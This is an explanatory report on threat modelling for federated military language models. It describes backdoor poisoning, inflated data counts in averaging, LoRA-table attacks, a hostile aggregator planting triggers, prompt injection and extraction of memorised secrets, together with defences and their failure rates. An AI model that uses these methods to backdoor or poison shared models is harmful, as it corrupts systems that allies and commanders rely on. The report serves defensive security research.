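# Using language models to find and assess threats to federated military AI systems before deployment

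## What threat design is, and what a federated military AI system is

Threat design means working out, before an AI system enters service, how an adversary could attack it and how each attack would affect military operations. The term comes from a proposal about federated military language models, which several allied armed forces train together while each keeps its data on its own systems. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) suggested that AI could trace the possible attacks on such a model and judge their effects, so that the allies can test and repair it before relying on it.

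The training method is federated learning. It appeals to an alliance because a model that summarises military reports has to learn from military reports, and states keep many of those secret even from their allies. A shared model could also draw on knowledge of terrain, equipment and languages that any one ally knows only slightly, a benefit that Lee and colleagues stress. The drawback is that nobody in the alliance can inspect all the training data, so a flaw, accidental or planted, may be in data that only one ally is allowed to read.

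Lee and colleagues ran no experiment. Most of the evidence on whether language models can find threats comes from civilian software, cloud systems and vehicles. For nearly every step of the procedure, it is still unclear how far this evidence applies to a military federation.

### One round of federated learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the model's output. Ordinary training needs the data in one place. Federated learning instead sends the model to each place where data is held, so the data doesn't have to move. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) traces the technique to a 2017 proposal by McMahan for training on data scattered across mobile devices, and mentions later pilots in medical diagnosis and fraud detection. For instance, the Taiwanese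 group Fubon Financial Holdings built a fraud model this way that had an 80 percent success rate and stopped NT$360 million from reaching criminals. RAND gives no figure for a comparable model built without federated training, so the case is decent evidence that the method works in a sensitive industry but doesn't show how much federation contributed.

A fictional coalition has four members, each a nation or force that trains a shared model on its own data. Member A holds 40,000 supply and sensor reports, B holds 30,000, C 20,000 and D 10,000. The shared model summarises such reports for a joint headquarters. For example, it might condense forty messages about fuel, spare parts and radar contacts into one page for a duty officer. A also runs the aggregator, the server that combines the members' contributions. One round of training has the four steps shown in Lee and colleagues' diagram of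 a military federation.

1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to every member, so that all four start from identical parameters.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own reports, inside its own network. The four copies drift apart, because the reports differ.
3. Each member returns an update, meaning its new parameters, together with the number of reports it trained on. The reports themselves never leave.
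4. The aggregator combines the four updates into one set of parameters, which becomes the shared model for the next round.

The rounds continue until more training barely changes the model. For the last step the standard rule is a weighted average:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value member k returns for a given parameter, nₖ is the number of reports member k trained on, n is the total number of reports across all members, and w is the value that goes into the new shared model. The aggregator computes this sum separately for every parameter. Suppose for one parameter, members A, B and C each return 0.2 and D returns 1.0.

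| Member | Reports (nₖ) | Share (nₖ / n) | Value returned (wₖ) | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.0 | | **0.28** |

(Some systems have members send the change in each parameter instead of its new value. The result is the same, because the shares add up to one.)

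D has pulled the shared value from 0.2 to 0.28, a tenth of the way towards its own figure, and D holds a tenth of the reports. This influence is modest and fair if D follows the rules. But A never receives D's reports and so cannot count them, which means that in this basic scheme nₖ is whatever D declares. If D claimed 90,000 reports, its share would rise to one half and the average to 0.6. The formula also sets no limit on the value that D returns.

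An honest member can also send an odd value. D may be the only member with units in high mountains, or its radar may produce reports in another format, and in either case its data should move the model in a new direction. An honest outlier and a hostile one can look alike to the aggregator, and the coalition agreed not to share the reports that would distinguish them. This causes much of the difficulty of securing a federation.

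On privacy, federated learning guarantees only that each member's raw reports stay on its own machines. RAND writes that it "localizes, aggregates, and anonymizes data". Training is local and the updates are aggregated, but none of the four steps anonymises anything. A language model can reproduce pieces of its training text, and Lee and colleagues put the extraction of secrets from the shared model first among their dangers.

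### Threats in the security engineer's sense

Finding weaknesses in a design before building it is an old habit in software security, where it goes by the name of threat modelling. Engineers draw the system, with its parts and the data that flow between them. They list what could go wrong at each point and decide what to do about it, ideally while changes are still cheap. Many of them use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types whose initials make up the name. Applied to the coalition, the six look like this:

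- **Spoofing** is passing oneself off as someone else: an outsider sends the aggregator an update in C's name.
- **Tampering** is unauthorised alteration, for example of the reports in B's training store.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when no record can prove otherwise. B returns a damaging update, later disowns it, and the logs cannot settle the dispute.
- **Information disclosure** is a leak, such as a summary that contains a depot's location and reaches someone with no right to see it.
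- **Denial of service** makes the system unavailable. If the aggregator goes down, no round can finish.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights one should not have, as when an account that may only read summaries acquires the power to replace the model.

All six describe something that happens to the system, but a commander cares about the operational consequence, meaning the resulting effect on a military task. For example, the system might leave a fuel shortage out of the morning summary. The operational consequence follows if the headquarters then holds back a convoy and a battalion cannot move. Threat design requires identifying the threat, the operational consequence and the attack pathway that joins them, which is the sequence of steps from the attacker's first access to the intended harm. It is mostly established threat modelling, except that a language model does much of the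 analysis and the effects must be traced through to military tasks. This language model is the analysis model, which is different from the shared model under study even if both come from the same supplier.

STRIDE predates language models, and two AI-specific attacks need their own names. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model depart from its instructions. The shared model takes in field reports, so anyone who can get text into a report can attempt prompt injection. Poisoning corrupts the model itself through its training data or the updates that members send to the aggregator. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two by when they occur: poisoning interferes with training, while prompt injection interferes with a model already in use.

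Prompt injection and poisoning differ in how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads. An injected instruction affects the model only while it is in the input and leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model behaves as before once the report is removed. Poisoned parameters go out to all four members at the start of the next round. Lee and colleagues warn that a single prompt injection can spread its effects through a whole federation, but under these definitions that requires a further step, such as a member training on the manipulated output. They use the term more loosely, presenting four scenarios (secret leakage, free-riding, disruption and misinformation) as prompt injection attacks, although the misinformation scenario begins with an attacker altering training text, which is poisoning. The distinction matters for defence because a filter on incoming messages does not stop a corrupted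 update.

### The proposal

Lee and colleagues work at KAIST (a South Korean science and technology university), the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses and Hansung University. They released the paper in January 2025 and later revised it. They call it a perspective paper, meaning that it argues for a direction and reports no results.

The proposed technical process has four stages. The first is vulnerability assessment, a search for weak points in the federation. The second is threat design, and its output feeds the third, a simulated contest in which some language models attack, others defend, and military specialists check that the exercise resembles real operations. Once the defences seem adequate, the fourth stage, monitoring, begins. More language models watch the deployed system for irregularities, automatic routines correct minor faults, and people examine the serious ones. A separate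 process, also using language models and human experts, would write the security policy.

Lee and colleagues describe threat design in about one sentence. They write that vulnerability assessments guide an "AI-driven" process of "pinpointing potential attack pathways and evaluating their operational repercussions". They do not specify a language model for this process, but that is the natural reading, because the attackers, defenders, monitors and policy drafters elsewhere in their framework are all language models. They give no algorithm. They also do not describe what information about the system the model would need, what form its findings would take, how it could judge an attack's effect on an operation without information about that operation, or how anyone would tell that the list of threats was complete enough to stop.

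In the coalition example, vulnerability assessment might find the weakness already described, that the aggregator accepts each member's declared number of reports without a check. Threat design has to describe how an attacker could use that weakness and what harm would follow. For example, an intruder gets into member D's training server, inflates the declared count, and returns parameters that make the model play down fuel shortages. Averaging carries the change into the shared model, the morning summaries become too optimistic, and the headquarters postpones a convoy it should have sent. Any of these steps could be wrong. D's server may be unreachable from outside, or the duty officer may get fuel figures by another route and never depend on the summary. The scenarios an analysis model writes are therefore hypotheses, however fluent, and someone still has to check them against the real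 system.

Lee and colleagues' account of prompt injection gives a reason to assess threats before deployment instead of relying on later monitoring. They say injected prompts often look like ordinary text and can therefore evade content filters and anomaly detection until they have done serious harm. If that is right, a force that relies on monitoring may respond too late. The argument is reasonable, and it applies at least as well to a slow distortion of the shared model.

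The sequence also depends heavily on its least developed stage. The simulated attackers target weaknesses that the earlier stages have identified. They are supposed to adapt during the contest and may find new ones, but a threat that those stages missed has a fair chance of going untested and reaching the field, where monitoring is the only remaining defence. The number of threats the analysis model misses is therefore at least as important as the number it finds.

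### What armed forces have tried so far

Lee and colleagues first state that military collaborations are increasingly adopting federated learning, but later write only that the military is increasingly considering it. Their example is the US Department of Defense, which they describe as exploring the method with universities, industry and allies. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 fit the more cautious wording, since they include demonstrations, a small NATO grant and a fair amount of marketing.

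The best documented work is FEDAIR, a Swedish project that applies federated learning to aerial reconnaissance. Its developer, Scaleout Systems, says that drones, operators' tablets and field command posts update models on data they collect themselves and share only the updates with a central server. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that NATO picked Scaleout, a company spun off from the university, in February 2025 for DIANA, its accelerator for young companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. The support is modest, at 100,000 euros plus training and access to test sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick*.

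FEDAIR got as far as a hardware test. Oracle, which supplied the portable computers, reports that local command centres acted as aggregators and kept nearby devices synchronised even when they had lost contact with central command. This arrangement has more layers than the coalition's single server, so a threat analyst has more machines to consider. Oracle publishes no measurements, including accuracy, the number of rounds, or a comparison with models trained in the usual way. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, which also relies on company statements, describes the project as an investigation of federated learning across drones and sensors. It adds that Scaleout has since partnered with AI Verse, a French maker of synthetic training images, to improve models for spotting drones and for surveillance.

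Tom's Hardware summarises a demonstration with the Swedish Air Force that Scaleout described in 2026. It used two ground sites, one at an air base with a stable link and one in a laboratory in Uppsala. The engineers degraded the laboratory's connection and then cut it. The laboratory site kept detecting objects at full speed and stored its results. When the link came back, it sent them in a fixed order of priority, with alerts ahead of model updates. The software coped with a lost connection, which is a real military problem, but as reported, the demonstration tested no other problem. Nobody tried to corrupt an update, the sites belonged to one country, and the task was object detection, which is very different from summarising text.

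Scaleout's statement that its software is "already deployed under an active licence" is the closest claim in these accounts to such a system being in service. Tom's Hardware places the licence, funding and demonstrations before any NATO procurement order or combat deployment. In a demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors the same year, a drone used a trained model on board to find and attack an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone needed no communication, and the demonstration did not test training across sites.

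Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, gives a more sober picture of how such a system would operate in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Small drones typically only run a model in flight, and retraining happens on the ground. There, software picks out the most useful images and a person labels them. The new version goes through a benchmark test and can run alongside the old one before an operator approves it. Sites then exchange updates where policy and connectivity allow. Hellander has a product to sell, which makes his statement that the updates "need to be secured, validated and audited" more credible. Each of these checks is a defence, but an attacker might also try to influence the people and tests behind it.

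Several better-known allied trials look similar but work differently. In April 2023 the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) flew drones over Upavon in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that they retrained models in flight and swapped models between the three nations' aircraft. But according to Janes (2023), the partners also shared the data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. The UK government also describes a "seamless exchange of data" in another AUKUS trial, where drones let an operator find and destroy ground targets. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* reports that British, American and Australian drone swarms passed information to one another instantly in the AWE26 experiment.

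Very close allies often seem to just share their data. Federated learning is more useful to a coalition that is larger or less trusting, where the possibility of a careless or hostile member is harder to dismiss. RAND urges Australia to build federated projects with roughly this kind of coalition, its Indo-Pacific partners, on disinformation, maritime tracking and cyber incidents. It suggests starting with low-risk projects, and it calls the cross-border use of federated learning against security threats "underutilized" in the region.

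Suppliers are already selling to this market. ExecutiveBiz's *T2S Solutions to Deploy Axonis Federated AI Infrastructure* covers a partnership to train and run models where defence and intelligence customers keep their data, but it names no armed force or system in the field. None of these accounts describes several states training one language model together, in a trial or in service. Classified programmes may exist, however, and most public information about the Swedish work comes from the company that sells the software.

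## Known threats to a jointly trained model

When an analysis model overlooks a threat, its output doesn't show the omission. People can notice it only by comparing the output with a reference list of threats compiled independently of the model. Lee and colleagues describe four scenarios, which are too few for such a list, but research on civilian federations supplies much of the rest.

It helps to sort threats by where they enter the federation, because the entry point usually determines who can stop them. For instance, only member D can inspect D's reports. For the fictional coalition of members A to D, a competent analysis should find at least these threats:

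| Entry point | Threat | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| A member's data | Poisoned text in an outside source | A source that members train on |
| A member's data | Altered reports | One member's training store |
| A member's update | Hidden trigger or general damage | One member's training server |
| A member's update | False report count | The number that a member declares |
| A member's update | Free-riding | The attacker's own membership |
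| The aggregator | Reconstruction of private text | Sight of individual updates |
| The aggregator | Tampering with the final model | The copy that goes out to members |
| The aggregator | Outage | A route to the server |
| The finished model | Extraction of memorised secrets | Permission to ask questions |
| The finished model | Prompt injection | Text in one incoming report |
| People | Approval of a corrupted version | An account or person with that authority |

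### Lee and colleagues' four scenarios

Much of what Lee and colleagues describe as prompt injection happens during training, which their own definition excludes.

Secret data leakage comes closest to the definition. An attacker with access to the shared model asks it many carefully worded questions, for example about missile locations or the status of surveillance systems. Specialists check the answers, and the attacker uses the confirmed ones to ask better questions. This works through the input of a deployed model, although the questions need not override the model's instructions. The scenario then continues with a poisoning attack, in which the attacker feeds the stolen material back into the federation through their own updates and leaves hidden flaws behind.

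A member can free-ride without using any prompt, by withholding its data while still receiving the shared model. Lee and colleagues worry that the model will lack important knowledge and that allies will stop trusting one another. Free-riding also slows the shared model's progress through the averaging formula. Suppose A declares its 40,000 reports but returns the model unchanged. Four tenths of the new average is then the old model, so the shared model moves only six tenths as far as the other three members' training would have taken it. Lee and colleagues call for detection methods and fair contribution rules, but detection won't be easy because a nearly unchanged update looks harmless.

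In the system disruption scenario, attackers collect the allies' updates as a baseline and insert prompts that cause small errors in reasoning about missions or equipment. They compare the shared model with a private copy to refine the errors. A prompt can spoil one answer, but the hidden biases that Lee and colleagues describe spreading through the federation would have to get into the model's parameters. Collecting the allies' updates is also difficult, because an ordinary member never sees them.

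Misinformation spread is the clearest case of poisoning. Attackers alter training text, change the model's parameters directly, and use experts to make the falsehoods credible. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (Yorkman and Reith, 2025), a survey for the US Department of Defense, lists prompt manipulation and data poisoning as separate threats. A reference list should also list each mechanism separately, so that an analysis model that finds "prompt injection" gets no credit for corrupted training data it missed.

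### Poisoned text in honest hands

The best studied form of poisoning is the hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that pair a word, phrase or topic with an output the attacker has chosen. The model learns the association but behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, which makes the flaw hard to find with ordinary tests.

A backdoor attack can succeed even if no member of the federation is hostile. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed ten honest members who had unknowingly picked up poisoned text from public or crowd-sourced data. They trained two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer trivia questions. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread across all the members,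 the trigger produced the attacker's answer 93 to 99.5 percent of the time. Even when only 2 percent was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

The attack's success also depended on how many members had poisoned data. When poisoned text made up a tenth of each affected member's data, the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time with one member in ten affected, and more than 60 percent of the time with four in ten. Zhao and colleagues explain that when updates are averaged, those from honest members partly cancel out because they pull the model in somewhat different directions, while every poisoned dataset pulls it in the same direction.

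They also tested three defences at the aggregator. Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, and FreqFed groups updates by their broad patterns and keeps the largest group. Both kept the trigger's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the members had poisoned text. Both failed badly beyond that point, because poisoned updates were then the majority. The third, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates before taking a robust average, and it gave little protection even when a smaller share of members had poisoned text.

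An alliance could cross the halfway mark without anyone noticing, because its members may well train on the same news archive or commercial dataset. Defence developers do use outside material, as Scaleout's partnership with a maker of synthetic images shows. The main defence therefore has to be inside each member's network, where staff can record the origin of training text and screen it before use. The other members can't verify that work without seeing the data. Relying on detection at the aggregator is a poor substitute, partly because the signs of poisoning fade. In the experiment, the pull of the poisoned data was strongest early in training and shrank once the model had learned the trigger.

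These results come from short trivia answers and from members whose data were statistically alike. The percentages may not hold for long military summaries, but the results suggest that a small amount of bad text can do disproportionate harm.

### Hostile updates

A malicious member has more freedom than someone who can only plant text, because it controls its own training and can send back any parameters it likes. The benchmark study *SoK* (2025) counts both malicious members and members compromised by an outsider as attackers. This suits an alliance, where a loyal ally with an intruder in its server may send the same update as a disloyal one.

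*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested hostile members in a federation of ten and proposed a defence of the same name. It used three models of about seven billion parameters (LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and five kinds of trigger, and poisoned half of each hostile member's data. The next table averages the LLaMA results over the five kinds of trigger. The row for four hostile members comes from the main test, where the trigger produced a hostile reply, and the other rows come from a follow-up test.

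| Hostile members out of ten | Trigger success with plain averaging | Hostile updates FedGraph rejected | Honest updates FedGraph rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 12% |
| 2 | 16% | 85% | 7% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% | 6% |
| 4 | 68% | 96% | 2% |

The averages hide large differences. With one hostile member, three of the five triggers never worked and one worked 37 percent of the time.

FedGraph is based on Chen, Xu and colleagues' observation that hostile members with a common aim send updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. Most defences instead look for an update that differs from the rest. FedGraph measures the similarity of every pair of updates, links those above a threshold, and describes each member by its position in the resulting network. It then looks for a group containing more than half the members and gives anyone outside it zero weight.

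This explains the weak detection in the first row, since a lone attacker has no partner to resemble. The damage there was small because one member in ten couldn't do much and the trigger almost never worked under FedGraph. In a coalition of four, a lone attacker could have far more weight and would be just as hard to spot. All the trained models, including those under FedGraph, did very poorly on standard measures of text quality, so the experiment's results may not carry over to a model good enough to field.

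Some attacks exploit the format of the update. Members often save bandwidth by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original parameters stay fixed. In the common LoRA method, the adapter consists of two thin tables of numbers, and the change to the model is their product. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that members send the two tables separately and that the systems they studied never check the product. An attacker can therefore send two tables that look harmless separately but produce a harmful change when multiplied.

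An attacker can send two tables that each look normal but whose product does not. Suppose each table is a single number. One honest member sends 2 and 0.1, and another sends 0.1 and 2, so both products are 0.2. An attacker who sends 2 and 2 stays within the range of the honest values in each position, but the product is 4, twenty times as large. Dong and colleagues report that their attack evaded standard anomaly detectors and worked on models from the LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 families. Multiplying the tables before checking them closes this gap, but the aggregator must still decide which complete updates to trust.

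### Why robust averaging struggles

Robust averaging combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. The simplest version replaces the mean with the median. In the coalition, D's value of 1.0 raised the mean from 0.2 to 0.28, but the median stays at 0.2, so D has no influence. That is the right result if D is hostile, but if D is the only member with mountain units, the shared model never learns what D knows, and the coalition loses one of its main reasons for having the federation.

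Other rules, which remove updates that lie far from the rest or point in a different direction, have the same problem. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* that differences between honest updates also make attackers harder to detect, because the aggregator has to tolerate a wide range of updates. In their experiment, two of six members were hostile, and the group trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. The attackers studied the honest updates and used a second model to produce imitations containing a harmful change, which was meant to make DistilBERT label articles with financial keywords as sports news. For several rounds the attackers did almost nothing. The attack's success rate then rose to 60 percent, while overall accuracy stayed around 83 percent and the similarity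 check never flagged either attacker.

Chen, Xu and colleagues measured how often such checks reject honest members' updates. With four hostile members out of ten, an established defence called FLAME caught between 8 and 31 percent of the hostile updates, depending on the trigger, and FreqFed caught between 1 and 45 percent. Both rejected about half of the honest updates, so a coalition using either would often discard an ally's update while accepting an attacker's.

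This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which FreqFed worked well until half the members were affected. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues gave every member similar data, whereas Chen, Xu and colleagues gave members different mixtures. But the hostile members also behaved differently in the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Differences in the members' data weakened FedGraph moderately. It caught 98 percent of hostile updates when the data were nearly alike and 85 percent when they differed most. Chen, Xu and colleagues write that greater differences also make the attacks stronger, but their table has the opposite pattern. Under plain averaging, the triggers worked 56 percent of the time with the most varied data and 66 to 73 percent with the most similar. They created the differences by sorting text into five groups by length and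 giving members different proportions of each. Allied forces differ in language, equipment and terrain, which is probably a much harder test.

### A hostile aggregator

Every defence so far assumes an honest aggregator. In the basic scheme, the aggregator sees each update, and the update carries traces of the training text because the words in a report affect how training changes the parameters. Someone who holds the update can estimate which words the report contained, then use another language model to arrange them into likely sentences.

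In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used this reconstruction to plant a hidden trigger. Their aggregator behaves correctly throughout training, then trains the final model further on poisoned examples just before releasing it. They first asked what kind of examples an attacker would need. Four members trained the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.1-8B on medical questions, and another language model graded its answers out of ten. Without tampering, the model scored 7.7.

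| Source of the poisoned examples | Trigger success | Grade on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.7 |
| Public medical data | 32% | 5.8 |
| Members' own data | 95% | 7.5 |

Using the members' own data made the attack effective and hard to notice. An aggregator isn't supposed to have that data, so it has to reconstruct it. Zhu and colleagues claim that, with reconstructed text, the trigger worked nearly 100 percent of the time with negligible harm to ordinary answers. They also claim that reconstructing from 5 to 20 percent of the members' training signals was enough. They report these results for medical, mental health and legal questions.

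The usual protection against reconstruction is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the aggregator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. But robust averaging and FedGraph both depend on comparing individual updates, so unless the coalition adopts more elaborate cryptography, it would have to choose between hiding its updates from A and letting A look for a hostile D. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop A from altering the model after the last round. Another member would need to test the released version for such changes, and because the trigger is unknown, a clean result would be only weak evidence that A hadn't altered the model.

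### The finished model and its users

Once training ends, an attacker no longer needs access to updates to extract training data. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, points out that the text a model memorises can include proprietary material from an organisation's own training runs. All four coalition members receive the model, so a captured terminal in D's network could expose a sentence that only A held.

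How often this would happen in a military federation is unknown. Lee and colleagues give no measurement, and the rates Zhu and colleagues report are for reconstruction from the updates, not from the model's answers. The coalition would have to measure leakage on its own model.

A common technical defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. In tests by Chen, Xu and colleagues, a standard version stopped every hidden trigger, but the model began to produce nonsense. They used only one noise level, and a lower one might damage the model less while also protecting it less. Until someone shows that differential privacy can protect this kind of model and keep it usable, simpler measures seem more dependable. Members can keep their most sensitive reports out of training, restrict who may query the model, and log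 repeated probing of the sort Lee and colleagues describe.

With little effort, members can label machine-written summaries and exclude them from training data to keep a prompt injection in one report from reaching the model's parameters.

The people who label data and approve new versions can also let a bad model through. A second approver from another member would help if one approver is corrupt or careless, but would do little against a hidden trigger that neither can see.

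### How realistic the attacks are

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to much of this research. It argues that laboratory attacks often assume too many hostile participants, let them take part in every round, and sometimes give them knowledge of honest updates. In a large federation, the aggregator picks a few participants at random each round. If it picks ten out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99 percent sure that at least four of those picked in a given round are hostile. The paper gives 1 to 10 percent as a more realistic hostile share.

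They then repeated six hidden-trigger attacks under stricter conditions, with random selection, differing data, slow devices and unreliable connections. They judged each attack by its average over the last tenth of the training rounds, because a final score can be high by chance. Many attacks became unstable or damaged the model enough that an operator would notice. On one set of tabular records, one attack stayed consistently effective while three others did much worse. Several attacks still worked well on film reviews and news articles, however, which is less reassuring for a model that reads reports.

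Chen, Zhao and colleagues limit their study to large fleets of devices such as phones and sensors. In a coalition of four large members, all four would normally take part in every round, so the argument from random selection does not apply. One hostile member is also a quarter of the membership, well above the 10 percent ceiling.

A hostile member's influence also depends on how much data it holds. Under plain averaging, one member with 40 percent of the reports has the same influence as four members with 10 percent each that send identical updates. If A were hostile, it would therefore resemble the four-in-ten case in the FedGraph experiment, where triggers worked 68 percent of the time on average. A hostile D would resemble the one-in-ten case, where they worked 10 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, since the hostile updates in that experiment were similar but not identical,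 but it suggests that threats should be designed for each member separately rather than for one generic hostile member.

Whether the objection about knowledge holds also depends on which member is compromised. The attack by Cai and colleagues requires the honest members' updates, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues regard as an impractical assumption. They are probably right if the intruder is at B, C or D. But A hosts the aggregator, so an intruder there could read everything the attack needs.

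The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that several hostile members would work together. In a group of four, two hostile members would mean two disloyal allies, or one adversary inside two national networks. A military training server should also be much harder to break into than a phone, although a hostile state can spend far more on one target than a criminal can on a network of hijacked devices. *XFED* (2026) removes part of the difficulty with an attack in which compromised members never communicate, but it targets classifiers, not models that write text.

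The share of hostile members in these experiments isn't obviously too high for a coalition, although assuming several cooperating attackers is harder to justify. But the experiments don't test the arrangement an alliance would most want to understand, which is one large hostile member among three honest ones with very different data. Zhu and colleagues had four members but put the attacker in the aggregator, and Cai and colleagues had two attackers among six members.

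An alliance's software may not include defences, either. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning. The alliance would probably get plain averaging by default, despite that method's weaknesses.

### Public catalogues

Public catalogues are another source for the reference list. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, collects tactics and techniques that attackers use against machine learning systems, together with real incidents. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS covers preparation, such as searching for a target's published research, as well as the attack itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which gives analysts common names for attacks and countermeasures.

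*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025) checked how complete ATLAS was. It gathered 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS incidents, 12 from a separate database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. Poisoning of federated learning was among the dominant techniques in the collection. ATLAS lacked some of the threats, including leakage of memorised data. A coalition that had copied its reference list from that version of ATLAS would have had no entry for this leakage, one of its most serious dangers, and an analysis model could have missed it without penalty.

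Foundjem and colleagues compiled their longer list using a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which extracted techniques from more than 300 articles. If the analysis model tends to miss similar threats, its list may agree with theirs because both omit the same ones. Human specialists should therefore check any borrowed list against the original incidents and papers. They also need to add details that no general catalogue can contain, such as that A holds 40 percent of the reports and runs the aggregator.

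## Describing the system and generating a list of threats

The language model used for the analysis needs a written description of how the coalition is organised, and the rest of threat design depends on that description. The model looks for threats to the system as described and tends to fill any gaps with guesses.

### What the analysis model needs to know

Threat modellers usually start with a data flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists its four elements. A process is running code, a data store holds data, an external entity is a person or program outside the designers' control, and data flows connect the other three. Engineers later added trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between areas with different levels of trust. In the coalition, D's training server is a process, its report archive is a data store and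 the duty officer is an external entity. D's update is a data flow that crosses a trust boundary when it passes from D's network to A's.

The diagram omits much of the information needed to design threats. It shows that D sends an update to the aggregator, but not that D alone decides how many reports to declare. The description must therefore also state who controls each component, who can change it, and who would notice a change, and name the military tasks that depend on the output, such as planning supply convoys.

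The description should also list what is still unknown. Suppose the coalition doesn't know whether A deletes the members' updates after each round. If the description omits this, the analysis model may assume an answer. Listing it as unknown lets the model write a threat that depends on the answer and gives A's engineers a question to settle.

*TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat modelling methods before proposing a new one, lists dependence on the quality of the diagram as one of STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses. This weakness will matter more for a coalition than for a company. Each member has to describe its own network, and the others can't verify the description. A complete description would also help an attacker, so members may withhold details that the analysis needs.

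### Invented architecture

*Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University, reports as its main finding that "LLMs often invent context". Given only a system description, a model makes up architectural details and then produces a plausible-sounding but naïve threat model.

If a description says only that four members send updates to a server, the analysis model might assume that the server keeps the updates in commercial cloud storage. It might then write a fluent threat, with a fix, about a publicly accessible storage folder that the coalition doesn't have. A reviewer would lose time on this threat, and the list would look more thorough than it is. The list might also omit the false report count, a threat that makes sense only to someone who knows how this federation computes its average.

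The researcher tried to prevent such inventions by having a language model interview the developer, while a second model judged when the answers contained enough detail. The system then listed the likely attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions for a person to verify, and searched for chains of threats across several components. The researcher tested the system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sample newsletter application and compared it with an existing tool, StrideGPT.

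The results are reported as recall, the share of threats on a reference list that the analysis model finds, and precision, the share of threats it names that are judged real. Here, a threat is judged real if it matches the reference list.

| Method | Precision | Recall, general threats | Recall, machine learning threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrideGPT | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Interview answers only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
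| Generated context only | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interview and generated context | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Full system with human verification | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

About six in seven of the threats that StrideGPT named had no match on the reference list. The full system found twice as many of the general threats as StrideGPT did, but the interview can't account for all of the improvement, because interview answers on their own did worse than StrideGPT on those threats. Most of the gain in recall came with the full system, and the figures don't separate the human's contribution from that of the other added steps.

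The sample is also tiny. Every recall figure for general threats is a multiple of one seventh, and every figure for machine learning threats is a multiple of one fifth, which would fit reference lists of seven and five threats. If so, the jump from 0.43 to 0.86 comes from finding three more threats. The researcher calls the sample too small to mean anything and never sought formal publication.

Another reason for not publishing was a suspicion that better models will make the interview unnecessary, since a coding agent can now read a whole repository and answer many of its own questions. This is a good argument for an application whose code is all in one place, but not for a federation. D's settings are on D's network, and no repository records how far a headquarters relies on its morning summary. A stronger model may ask better questions, but it will still need somebody at D to answer them.

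### Four ways of asking

Even with a good description of the system, a language model's performance can depend on how it is prompted. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) tested language models on threat modelling for cloud infrastructure, and *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) notes that their performance varied substantially with the prompting strategy.

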